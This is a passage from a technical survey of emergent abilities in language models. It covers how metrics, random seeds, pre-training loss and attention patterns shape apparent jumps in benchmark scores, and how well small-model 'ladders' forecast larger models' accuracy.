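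Near the floor or the ceiling, differences in ability barely affect the score. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) proposes reporting estimated ability instead of accuracy and choosing items to suit each model. Accuracy weights every item equally, but an ability estimate accounts for difficulty, so it could delay saturation by giving more weight to differences between strong models on hard items. Choosing items this way also reduces the number of questions needed. Truong and colleagues needed only 50 per benchmark to estimate how a new model's scores scale. But if a model solves every item, its ability could lie anywhere above the difficulty of the hardest ones, and only harder items can narrow the range. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a related formula to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

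### When easy and hard items move in opposite directions

The logistic formula assumes that a more capable model is more likely to solve each item, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out. Under that assumption, a flat benchmark score means that every item is too easy or too hard. If the assumption is wrong, the score could also be flat because models are getting better at some items and worse at others.

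Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this pattern on MMLU. They tested 56 open models and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. To measure difficulty, they used the average score of the models below the level of compute at which MMLU accuracy jumps, about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Their metric is a relative of the Brier score:

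score = −(1 − share(correct))²

As before, the share is the correct option's probability after rescaling the listed options' probabilities to sum to 1. The score runs from −1 to 0, where higher is better, and doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

As compute increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, then rose again, while scores on the hardest fell and then rose. Before the jump, these trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The jump began at about the point where scores on the easy questions started their second rise, because from then on both groups were improving. Zhao writes the score of such a benchmark as π × easy + (1 − π) × hard, where π is the share of easy items. Here are invented accuracies for four models of increasing size, with π at one half.

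| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 40% | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| Hard half | 10% | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| Whole benchmark | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models learn to follow before they learn to resist it. One question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave it an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse here than one that guesses. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to deep double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. The similarity between the curves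 doesn't establish that they have the same cause.

Part of the cancelling is arithmetic, because if the average over all questions is flat, a rise in one group must come with a fall in another. The regular shapes of the trends and the improvement in both groups after the jump are more informative. The sorting didn't use the larger models, so it can't have produced that improvement.

The smaller models were close to chance on MMLU, so some questions probably landed in the easiest group because those models happened to assign the right option a high probability. One question in that group asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The smaller models gave the correct answer, 90%, an average probability of 0.44, but few people would call the question easy.

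The pattern also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used accuracy, the hardest groups fell to near zero and stayed there. When they skipped the rescaling to the listed options, no group got worse at any stage on two other tasks, arithmetic and questions in Persian. In all, they found opposite trends on six tasks with jumps, although the one on analogies fitted the pattern poorly. The trends were absent on ARC, HellaSwag and a test of story comprehension, where scores improve steadily.

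### Forecasting from the two groups

Wu and Lo based a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, on this pattern. It uses only models below the jump and divides the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds. It fits a fifth-degree polynomial, which can rise, fall and rise again, to the scores on the easy third, and a second-degree polynomial, which can fall and then rise, to the scores on the hard third. The method extends both curves to larger models, averages them, and converts the result into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the small models.

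Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich with an S-shaped curve fitted directly to the small models' accuracy. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the steep rise. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich captured. Wu and Lo judge the forecasts by how closely the curves follow the real scores on a chart, so they show that Slice-and-Sandwich gets the shape right more often, but they don't give a margin of error for its predictions.

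A real forecaster would have a harder job than Wu and Lo, who located each jump by eye, from accuracy scores that included the larger models, and used that point to decide which models to fit. When they fitted only models up to about 2 × 10²² FLOP on MMLU, instead of 3 × 10²², the fifth-degree version no longer captured the trend. Polynomials of higher degree also forecast badly. Much of the predicted rise comes from the choice of curve, because a second-degree polynomial that has fallen and levelled off can only go up. Someone who didn't already expect a rise would have little reason to choose it.

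### Many sudden skills, one smooth curve

Averaging can also hide jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the smooth fall in a language model's loss is the sum of many abrupt changes. They call the units of learning quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, such as continuing a numbered list, and a model either has it or doesn't.

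Their model rests on three assumptions. Prediction depends on a list of such skills, networks learn the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which text calls on the skills follows a power law. If k is a skill's position in the list and α is a positive constant, then

frequency of skill k ∝ k^(−(α + 1))

Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that the loss on it is high if the model lacks the skill and low if the model has it. After a model has learned the first n skills, the excess loss is proportional to the total frequency of all the others. Adding up those frequencies gives approximately

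excess loss ∝ n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss falls as a power law in size with the same exponent. When α is 1, for example, the hundredth skill matters for about 0.006% of predictions, and learning it removes about 1% of the remaining excess loss. That step would be too small to notice on the overall curve, but scores on a benchmark that tested only this skill would go from failure to success.

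Michaud and colleagues first showed that this can happen, using an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100, chosen at random for that task, contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law. As the amount of data or the size of the network increased, the overall loss fell as a power law, but the loss on a single task stayed high up to some scale and then dropped almost to zero. Because the dataset was built from separate skills, this shows that the mechanism works but leaves open whether language is also made up of separate skills.

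Even here, the theory underestimated the exponent for the fall in loss over training steps, predicting 0.29 when the experiment gave about 0.45. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent, though it predicts the one for parameters well.

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of real language. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest model didn't fit. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They interpret the gradual cases as tokens that depend on many skills. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because abrupt curves support it and gradual ones don't count against it. They had only one training run at each size and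 acknowledge that noise could have produced some of the sharp drops.

For their last piece of evidence, they tried to find the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped tokens whose loss responded similarly to changes in the model's parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Given the loss exponent, the theory implies that group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measured slope is compatible with the theory, but many other values would have been too. On the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

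They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. If learning does come in discrete pieces, the theory also explains why some benchmarks jump and others don't. Scores will rise steeply on a benchmark whose skills lie close together in the learning order and gradually on one whose skills lie far apart, much as they do when item difficulties are clustered or spread out.

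### From the average to single items

Different changes on individual items can produce the same rise in a benchmark's average score. If the score on a 1,000-item benchmark rises from 50% to 60%, 100 items may have gone from always being answered wrong to always being answered right, or the chance of a correct answer may have risen by 10 percentage points on every item. Or 300 items may have changed from wrong to right while 200 changed from right to wrong.

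A 60-point jump between two models requires the second to improve on at least 60% of the items. This suggests a change that affects many items at once, such as learning to answer with a letter or passing the difficulty at which the items cluster. Any single item can still change abruptly when the overall curve is smooth.

Averaging over items can also change the curve from an exponential to something close to a power law. On a single item, the chance of failing all k attempts falls exponentially as k grows. If a benchmark's items have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing every time is 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law. After ten attempts, that average is 9%, compared with 0.1% for a single item with a success rate of one half. Truong and colleagues report that the power laws researchers have found in pass@k scores arise in a similar way, from benchmarks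 with many extremely hard items, although no single item follows a power law.

Finding out how a particular skill changed requires scores for individual items. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes POLCA, a method that groups examples by how their loss changes during training and finds concepts that a model learned abruptly while the overall loss curve showed nothing unusual. Comparing models of different sizes also requires ruling out chance, so Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models at each size from different seeds, then checking whether the average loss on an item still drops suddenly.

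## Jumps that remain under a continuous metric

To check whether a scoring rule caused a jump, researchers can keep the models, questions and prompts the same, switch to a continuous metric, and see whether a sharp change is left. Zhao gives a formula for the artefact that this test should expose. Let Z(s) be a continuous score for a model of scale s, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and let τ be the level needed for a pass. A pass-or-fail benchmark reports

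A(s) = probability that Z(s) > τ

If Z rises gradually while A jumps, the threshold produced the jump. If Z jumps too, something else must have contributed, which could be a real change in the models, a wide gap between the tested model sizes, or a lucky random seed. Zhao therefore recommends further checks, such as comparing items of similar difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking for a change inside the model.

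Under a continuous metric, small changes in a model's probabilities produce only small changes in the score, but the score still changes fast if those probabilities do.

### Scores plotted against loss

Most scaling curves have model size or training compute on the horizontal axis. Du and colleagues instead used pre-training loss, a model's average loss on the general text it learns from. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. The models shared the same training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and basic design.

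On each benchmark, the copies from all three models fell along the same curve. A small model trained longer scored about the same as a large model trained less if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens, gave similar results.

Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option also improved only below that loss, as did the Brier score relative to random guessing. The flat stretch on those two benchmarks therefore didn't come from scoring only the model's top-ranked option.

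The researchers didn't rescore GSM8K, which uses exact match on the final answer to a multi-step problem, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat stretch on two of the four benchmarks. Scores also climb gradually once they rise above chance at 2.2, so the results are good evidence for a threshold but weaker evidence for a sudden gain.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition based on these results. An ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower pre-training loss. To connect this with model size, they use a standard formula for loss when the amount of training text is fixed:

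loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N is again the number of parameters, N₀ and α are positive constants, and L∞ is the loss that would remain even in an infinitely large model. If an ability appears when the loss drops below η, the smallest model that has it is

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

If η is 2.2, L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3, the ability appears at about 10 × N₀. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, it appears at about 5.5 × N₀. A fixed loss threshold can therefore correspond to many size thresholds, which helps explain why the 2022 thresholds varied between model families. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA with 13 billion parameters can beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU because it was trained on more text, with better filtering.

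Plotting a score against model size instead of loss also changes how steep the curve looks. With the first set of numbers, doubling the size of a model at the threshold lowers its loss only from 2.20 to 2.11, and the next doubling lowers it to 2.03. A score that rises quickly as loss falls may therefore rise slowly as models grow.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to these models, since a different tokenizer or collection of text would change the loss. At a given loss, whether a model beats chance probably also depends on how well its training has prepared it for the test. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, training on practice questions let much smaller models score above chance on MMLU, and this training is unlikely to have reduced their loss on general text by much.

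### Two hundred networks of the same size

Du and colleagues' longest experiment had one training run for each of three sizes, so it provides little evidence about the effect of chance. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size, changing only the seed. These were small networks trained from scratch on an artificial task. They learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answers backwards with hints to mark matching digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit sums. Some experiments varied the number of layers, and others varied their width.

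At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. To see how this affects a scaling curve, suppose that successful networks score 90%, failed ones score 0%, and larger networks succeed more often.

| | Size A | Size B | Size C | Size D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of networks that succeed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Mean score | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
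| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The mean score rises by 18 points at each step, but the most common score jumps by 90 points between B and C. Someone who trains one network at each size has about a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, which could come at any of the three steps. The chance that the score falls at least once as size increases is about 39%.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their addition results. The most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, but the mean changed more gradually. The share of networks scoring above 20% and the average score within that group also changed more gradually, apart from one step discussed below.

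Exact match could have split the networks artificially, so the researchers also used a continuous metric. For each sum, they took the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these values over the test. Like exact match, this metric is sensitive to a single bad token, but it has no cut-off. An average over all the tokens could have hidden the failures, because errors were rare. The networks still formed two groups under the continuous metric.

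These results count against both sides of the debate. The networks remained sharply divided under a continuous metric, although Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests that such a metric should turn a jump into a gradual improvement. Some networks of a given size had the ability and others lacked it, which conflicts with the threshold size implied by Wei and colleagues' definition. A published jump could mark the size at which success became likely, or only the first size at which the developers happened to get a network with the ability.

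In a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, the random seed alone could change the shape of the curve. For contrast, Zhao and colleagues picked two extreme cases out of 250 seeds, the one with the highest breakthroughness and the one with the highest linearity. With the same data and settings, the first gave a sudden jump and the second a nearly steady rise. Networks of different sizes are unrelated even if they share a seed number, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

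### The same split on MMLU

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family. They reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. For the 500-million-parameter version, they repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

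With 5% practice questions in the mixture, most of the models scored close to 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they weren't giving valid multiple-choice answers. With 10%, some stayed near 0% while others scored 25% or more. When practice questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 models scored around or above 25%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently with 10%.

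The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The weakest models also fell into groups by loss that were not visible in their accuracy. But loss on the training data had a single smooth peak, so the groups don't simply reflect better and worse training runs.

This brings the result closer to real language models, but it mostly concerns the answer format and doesn't show that models suddenly acquire knowledge of law or medicine. The original Qwen models could already answer MMLU questions, and the damaged copies had to relearn how. The copies differed mainly in whether they gave valid answers, which fits the earlier evidence that learning to use answer letters can change the scores on thousands of items at once.

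### Whether averaging over seeds removes the jump

For most of the addition results, the average over seeds changes gradually, so the jump comes from training too few networks. In two cases, the change is still sharp after averaging.

The exception in the addition experiment was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful networks suddenly appeared. In the experiments on width, they appeared when each layer had two attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) instead of one. Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks didn't succeed until they were larger than this, so someone who tested only one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

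The usual way to investigate a suspicious gap is to train models of intermediate sizes, but layers come in whole numbers, so there is no intermediate depth between two layers and three. Extra width doesn't always make up for missing depth. On the counting task, one-layer networks of every tested width were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on and failed at longer ones.

The other case is a grammar task, with 80 seeds per setting, in which networks had to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. The researchers varied how many of the other training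 sentences had a clause embedded in the middle. Such sentences encourage networks to learn the correct rule.

When these sentences reached 10% of the data, mean accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80%. Individual networks were still split, with some at 0% and the rest between 80% and 100%. Averaging didn't make the jump gradual, although the experiment varied the composition of the data rather than the size of the network. Testing more mixtures below 10% might also have shown a more gradual rise.

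Even where the average changes gradually, it may not match the score of any individual network. In the invented table, the mean at size B is 36%, but every network scores either 0% or 90%. The average helps someone estimate the odds of success before training, but a developer who can afford only one training run will get one of those two scores.

Averages can also suggest that an ability gets worse with size. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose as networks got wider. The successful networks improved throughout, but the mean dipped because fewer networks succeeded.

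### Jumps during training and jumps across sizes

Some of these results compare checkpoints of one network during training, while others compare separately trained networks of different sizes. A jump during training can lead to a jump across sizes if larger networks learn the ability earlier, because smaller networks may then finish training without having learned it.

In this invented example, networks of five sizes each learn an ability abruptly. At every size, networks trained from different seeds learn it at times spread evenly between half and one and a half times the average, and training ends at step 143,000.

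| Average step at which the ability appears | 280,000 | 200,000 | 140,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of networks that have it when training ends | 1% | 22% | 52% | 93% | 100% |

Every network changes abruptly, but the share of networks with the ability rises over several network sizes. A tester with one finished network per size would see only that each one fails or succeeds.

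Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar pattern in real language models. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size and checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps for most of training. In one test, the prompt gave a series of numbers, then repeated it without the last number, which the model had to supply. In others, the model had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

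They counted an ability as present when the correct token was the most probable. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the repeated series, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. They learned it at different times depending on the seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average. The results for the numbered list also strengthen Michaud and colleagues' evidence for abruptly learned skills, which came from only one training run at each size.

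The most-probable-token rule is a threshold, so the researchers also tracked the correct token's probability, which is continuous. It stayed very low for much of training and then rose steeply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. But a steep rise in probability could come from steady progress on another scale. If the log-odds of the correct token rise steadily from −4 to 4, for example, its probability goes from about 2% to 98%, with most of the increase in the middle.

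### Moving an ability to an earlier copy

Baherwani and colleagues next examined the models' attention heads. A head's weights control how much information each token receives from the tokens before it. On the repeated series, two important heads changed from spreading their weights almost evenly to following clear patterns. One attended to the previous token, and the other attended to the token to copy.

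The researchers took the last saved copy without the ability and the first one with it. They ran the same prompt through both, replacing only one head's attention map in the earlier copy with the map from the later one. After testing each head separately, they selected the 16 with the largest effect on the correct token's probability and replaced those maps together. This recovered most of the improvement, and replacing more heads had a larger effect than replacing fewer.

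The earlier copy could therefore already do most of the rest of the computation but lacked the right attention patterns. This is stronger evidence of a real change than the probability curve alone, because altering the suspected cause reproduces the effect. But the two copies were usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show that the other parts were ready much earlier. A gradual change within those 1,000 steps would also look abrupt.

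The researchers studied one prompt at a time because a model learned different examples of the same task at different points in training. A benchmark made up of many such prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. When the researchers compared several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance, though in one model the overlap was only 7%. The prompts seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms.

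Baherwani and colleagues studied why attention patterns are hard to learn by training toy models on strings of 16 random bits. For each output, the network had to determine whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the count odd or even. A network can therefore get closer to the right attention pattern without predicting the answer any better. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped as the network learned the bits for one output after another.

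When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct bits, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. Longer inputs made the task harder. With 32 bits, the networks learned almost no version of the task within 10,000 steps, except those where an output depended on one bit or on all of them. Here the loss itself has an all-or-nothing element that comes from the task, so rescoring the answers wouldn't remove it.

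### Gradual change behind a sudden score

A continuous metric can change sharply without an abrupt change inside the network. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but begins to solve new ones only much later.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer toy model to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model quickly reached 100% accuracy on those pairs but did poorly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The loss on the other pairs also stayed high for a long time before falling, so the jump remains under a continuous metric.

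The researchers then worked out how the finished network does the sum. It represents each number as an angle, so adding two numbers becomes a rotation around a circle. For inputs a and b, the contribution to the score of each possible answer c is approximately proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This value is largest when c is the correct answer. The frequency k sets how many times the angle goes around the circle as the input runs from 0 to 113. The network mainly used five frequencies. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

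Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could measure how the rotation method developed in earlier copies of the network. Restricted loss keeps only the five important frequencies and shows how well the method works without interference. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and shows how much the network depends on them. Both changed continuously before the jump in test accuracy.

They divide training into three phases. The network first memorises its examples, then gradually builds the rotation method while still relying on memory. In the last phase, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) removes the memorised answers, and performance on new pairs jumps. Without the penalty, grokking didn't occur. The jump in the score was real, but the network had already built the method behind it before the score rose.

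Barez and colleagues caution that grokking experiments differ from language-model training in dataset size, number of passes through the data and strength of weight decay. No study has shown that their numerical findings apply to language-model training.

Their survey does describe a sudden change in language models under a continuous metric. Olsson and colleagues (2022) compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th to measure how much a model benefits from the extra context. The difference changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same period that the models formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. When the researchers changed the networks' design to make these heads easier to form, one-layer models gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed,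 and deeper models gained it earlier.

Individual attention heads may change less suddenly than the score. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and together produced a sharp transition. In Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models, however, some attention maps changed markedly between neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers therefore have to check, for each ability, whether a sudden change in score has a sudden cause.

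### Abrupt changes that the overall loss hides

The mismatch can also run the other way, with abrupt changes behind a smooth overall loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for them with POLCA, the method mentioned earlier. Besides following each example separately, POLCA estimates how much of each change in loss came from movement in a particular direction among the model's parameters. For a small movement, the contribution of one direction is approximately

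change in loss ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

The full method also corrects for curvature. It then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. Grouping them by direction also picked out examples that required carrying a digit, a skill that the ordinary curves hadn't revealed. They also report interpretable groups in an English language model.

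Their rule for dating a breakthrough looks for the point where a curve's rate of change shifts most:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the loss at step t, and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The rule chooses the t that makes this expression largest, and the breakthrough counts as hidden if the average date for a group falls where the ordinary loss curve is flat. But almost any curve has such a maximum, even a gently bending one, so the date alone doesn't show that the change was abrupt. The result also depends on which directions the researchers choose. A sharp change along one of them may show how a model learned a skill without producing a jump in any score a user would see.

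### How far the evidence reaches

The table separates the toy experiments from those on language models.

| Evidence | Networks | Comparison that shows the sharp change | Continuous measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, MMLU and C-Eval | Language models, up to 32 billion parameters | Stages of training, at several sizes | Probability of the correct option |
| Zhao and colleagues, addition | Toy models | Different seeds and sizes | Largest token loss |
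| Zhao and colleagues, MMLU | Partly reset language models, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | Different seeds and training mixtures | Loss on MMLU |
| Baherwani and colleagues, single prompts | Language models, up to 410 million parameters | Stages of training | Probability of the correct token |
| Nanda and colleagues, clock addition | Toy model | Stages of training | Loss on new pairs |

The clearest test of a jump across sizes would be to train many networks from scratch at each of many sizes and score them with a continuous metric. Among these studies, only the toy experiments come close to this. The Pythia experiments include several seeds and sizes of real language models, but Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments cover only elementary abilities and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

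It is also unclear how much chance matters in larger models. Barez and colleagues cite work by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially. Those results are more consistent than the split between success and failure in the addition experiments. Both findings could hold if most abilities are learned reliably and chance matters mainly for those near the limit of what a network can learn.

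## Whether a smooth metric lets anyone predict the jump

A metric that improves gradually is easier to extrapolate to larger models than a score that stays at zero, but this only gives a forecast of that metric. To predict when models will start getting long sums right, a forecaster has to estimate a future model's loss, then work out which exact-match score corresponds to that loss.

In his 2023 reply to critics, Wei agreed that a smooth "surrogate" metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict a score they cared about more, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy this way. He also described the missing experiment, in which researchers would take the loss and accuracy of some small models, forecast the loss of a large one, and convert that forecast into a score. Several groups have since run versions of it.

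### From compute to loss to accuracy

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast the benchmark scores of OLMo 2, a family of open models, in two steps. The first step predicts the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of a benchmark's correct answers, divided by their length in bytes:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

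N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second step converts the task loss into accuracy through an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = t − h / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

The constant t is the accuracy of a near-perfect model, and t − h is roughly the score from guessing. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the climb, and k sets how steep the climb is. The researchers fitted all the constants to small models, separately for each benchmark. When they tried to predict accuracy directly from N and D, the average error was over 30 percentage points.

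For HellaSwag, t is 0.99, h is 0.73, k is 12.74 and L₀ is 0.77. The table shows what happens on this curve if the loss forecast is 0.05 too low.

| True loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 27.1% | 28.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| 0.55 | 94.8% | 96.7% | 1.9 |

The same error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about 1 point on the flat part of the curve and 11 points in the middle of the climb. At a loss of 0.77, that error is between 6% and 7%. Errors of this size occur in practice, since the researchers' loss forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model were off by 0.2% to 18.5%, depending on the benchmark, although the HellaSwag forecast was off by only 1.2%. HellaSwag also has the steepest of the eight curves they fitted. On CommonsenseQA, which has the gentlest, an error of 0.05 shifts the predicted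 score by at most 2.4 points.

They found a more extreme case with another version of the loss, which also accounts for the wrong options. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a 0.6% error in this loss became a 2.9% error in accuracy on PIQA. On ARC Challenge, a 4.7% error in the loss became a 19.5% error in accuracy.

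### When the small models are all on the floor

Even with an accurate loss forecast, the forecaster needs to know the midpoint, L₀. The formula uses only the difference between L and L₀, so an error of 0.05 in the midpoint affects the prediction as much as an error of 0.05 in the loss.

The loss can fall along a perfect power law through all the small models and still give almost no information about where the score will start to climb. Suppose every small model has a HellaSwag loss of 1.10 or more. A curve with its midpoint at a loss of 0.77 predicts a score of 27.1% for the best of them, and a curve with its midpoint at 0.67 predicts 26.3%. HellaSwag has about 10,000 items, so the standard error of a score in this range is about 0.4 points, and the small models' scores barely distinguish the two curves. But for a larger model with a loss of 0.72, the first curve predicts 74% and the second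 51%.

The loss forecast also gets worse with distance from the models used to fit it. Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty about a power law's exponent widens the forecast with the logarithm of that distance. If the fitted exponent is 0.01 too high, the forecast of the loss above its floor is 2% too low at ten times the compute of the largest small model, and almost 7% too low at 1,000 times. In the middle of the HellaSwag curve, that 7% corresponds to about 4 points of accuracy. Uncertainty about the floor widens the forecast further.

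### Forecasts from models already on the climb

Before Wei wrote his reply, OpenAI had published a forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on coding problems, based on much smaller models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, report that the forecast spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute. They call it a "post-emergence" forecast, meaning that the small models had already begun to succeed. Those early successes gave OpenAI a trend to extend. Wei pointed to a different curve in the same OpenAI report, on which scores fell over several model sizes and then rose sharply.

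Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts had a shorter range but covered more benchmarks. They wanted to predict the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To do this, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. The whole ladder took about 1% of the compute of the two larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

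| Benchmark | Items | Error at 7 billion parameters (points) | Error at 13 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The top four rows are good evidence that a smooth surrogate can predict multiple-choice accuracy, which Wei had doubted. The same ladder predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on PIQA, HellaSwag and Social IQa to within 3 points. The two ARC forecasts are much less accurate, mostly because the loss formula overestimated the large models' loss.

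A forecaster can get some warning of such failures. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much their largest ladder model's loss on each benchmark varied over its last ten saved copies. Benchmarks with more variation tended to have larger errors in the step from loss to accuracy (a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter model). The researchers had excluded BoolQ and Winogrande because the results were too noisy, so the eight benchmarks in the table are a somewhat favourable selection.

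Including the wrong options in the loss reduced the forecast error on four benchmarks and increased it on the other four, even though those options can decide whether a model earns a point. On MMLU, the error rose to 9 points for the smaller target model and 10 for the larger.

None of this was a forecast of a jump, however. Bhagia and colleagues used the cloze format, in which scores start to rise above chance at small scales. According to their fitted formulas, the ladder models' accuracy already ranged from about 33% to 71% on HellaSwag and from 27% to 39% on MMLU. Bhagia and colleagues could locate HellaSwag's midpoint because they had models on both sides of it.

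In the lettered format, the small models scored at chance, so they were no help in predicting the large models' scores. The two large models' scores rose suddenly early in training, at around step 70,000 of 928,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and around step 20,000 of 596,000 for the other. For each model, the rise came at nearly the same time on all the benchmarks, as would be expected if the model had just learned to answer with letters. No S-curve fitted the whole course of training.

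The researchers therefore fitted the curve to copies of the large models saved after the jump, and predicted their final MMLU accuracy to within half a point. But by then, training had used about half of the smaller model's compute and a quarter of the larger one's.

### Bringing the jump forward

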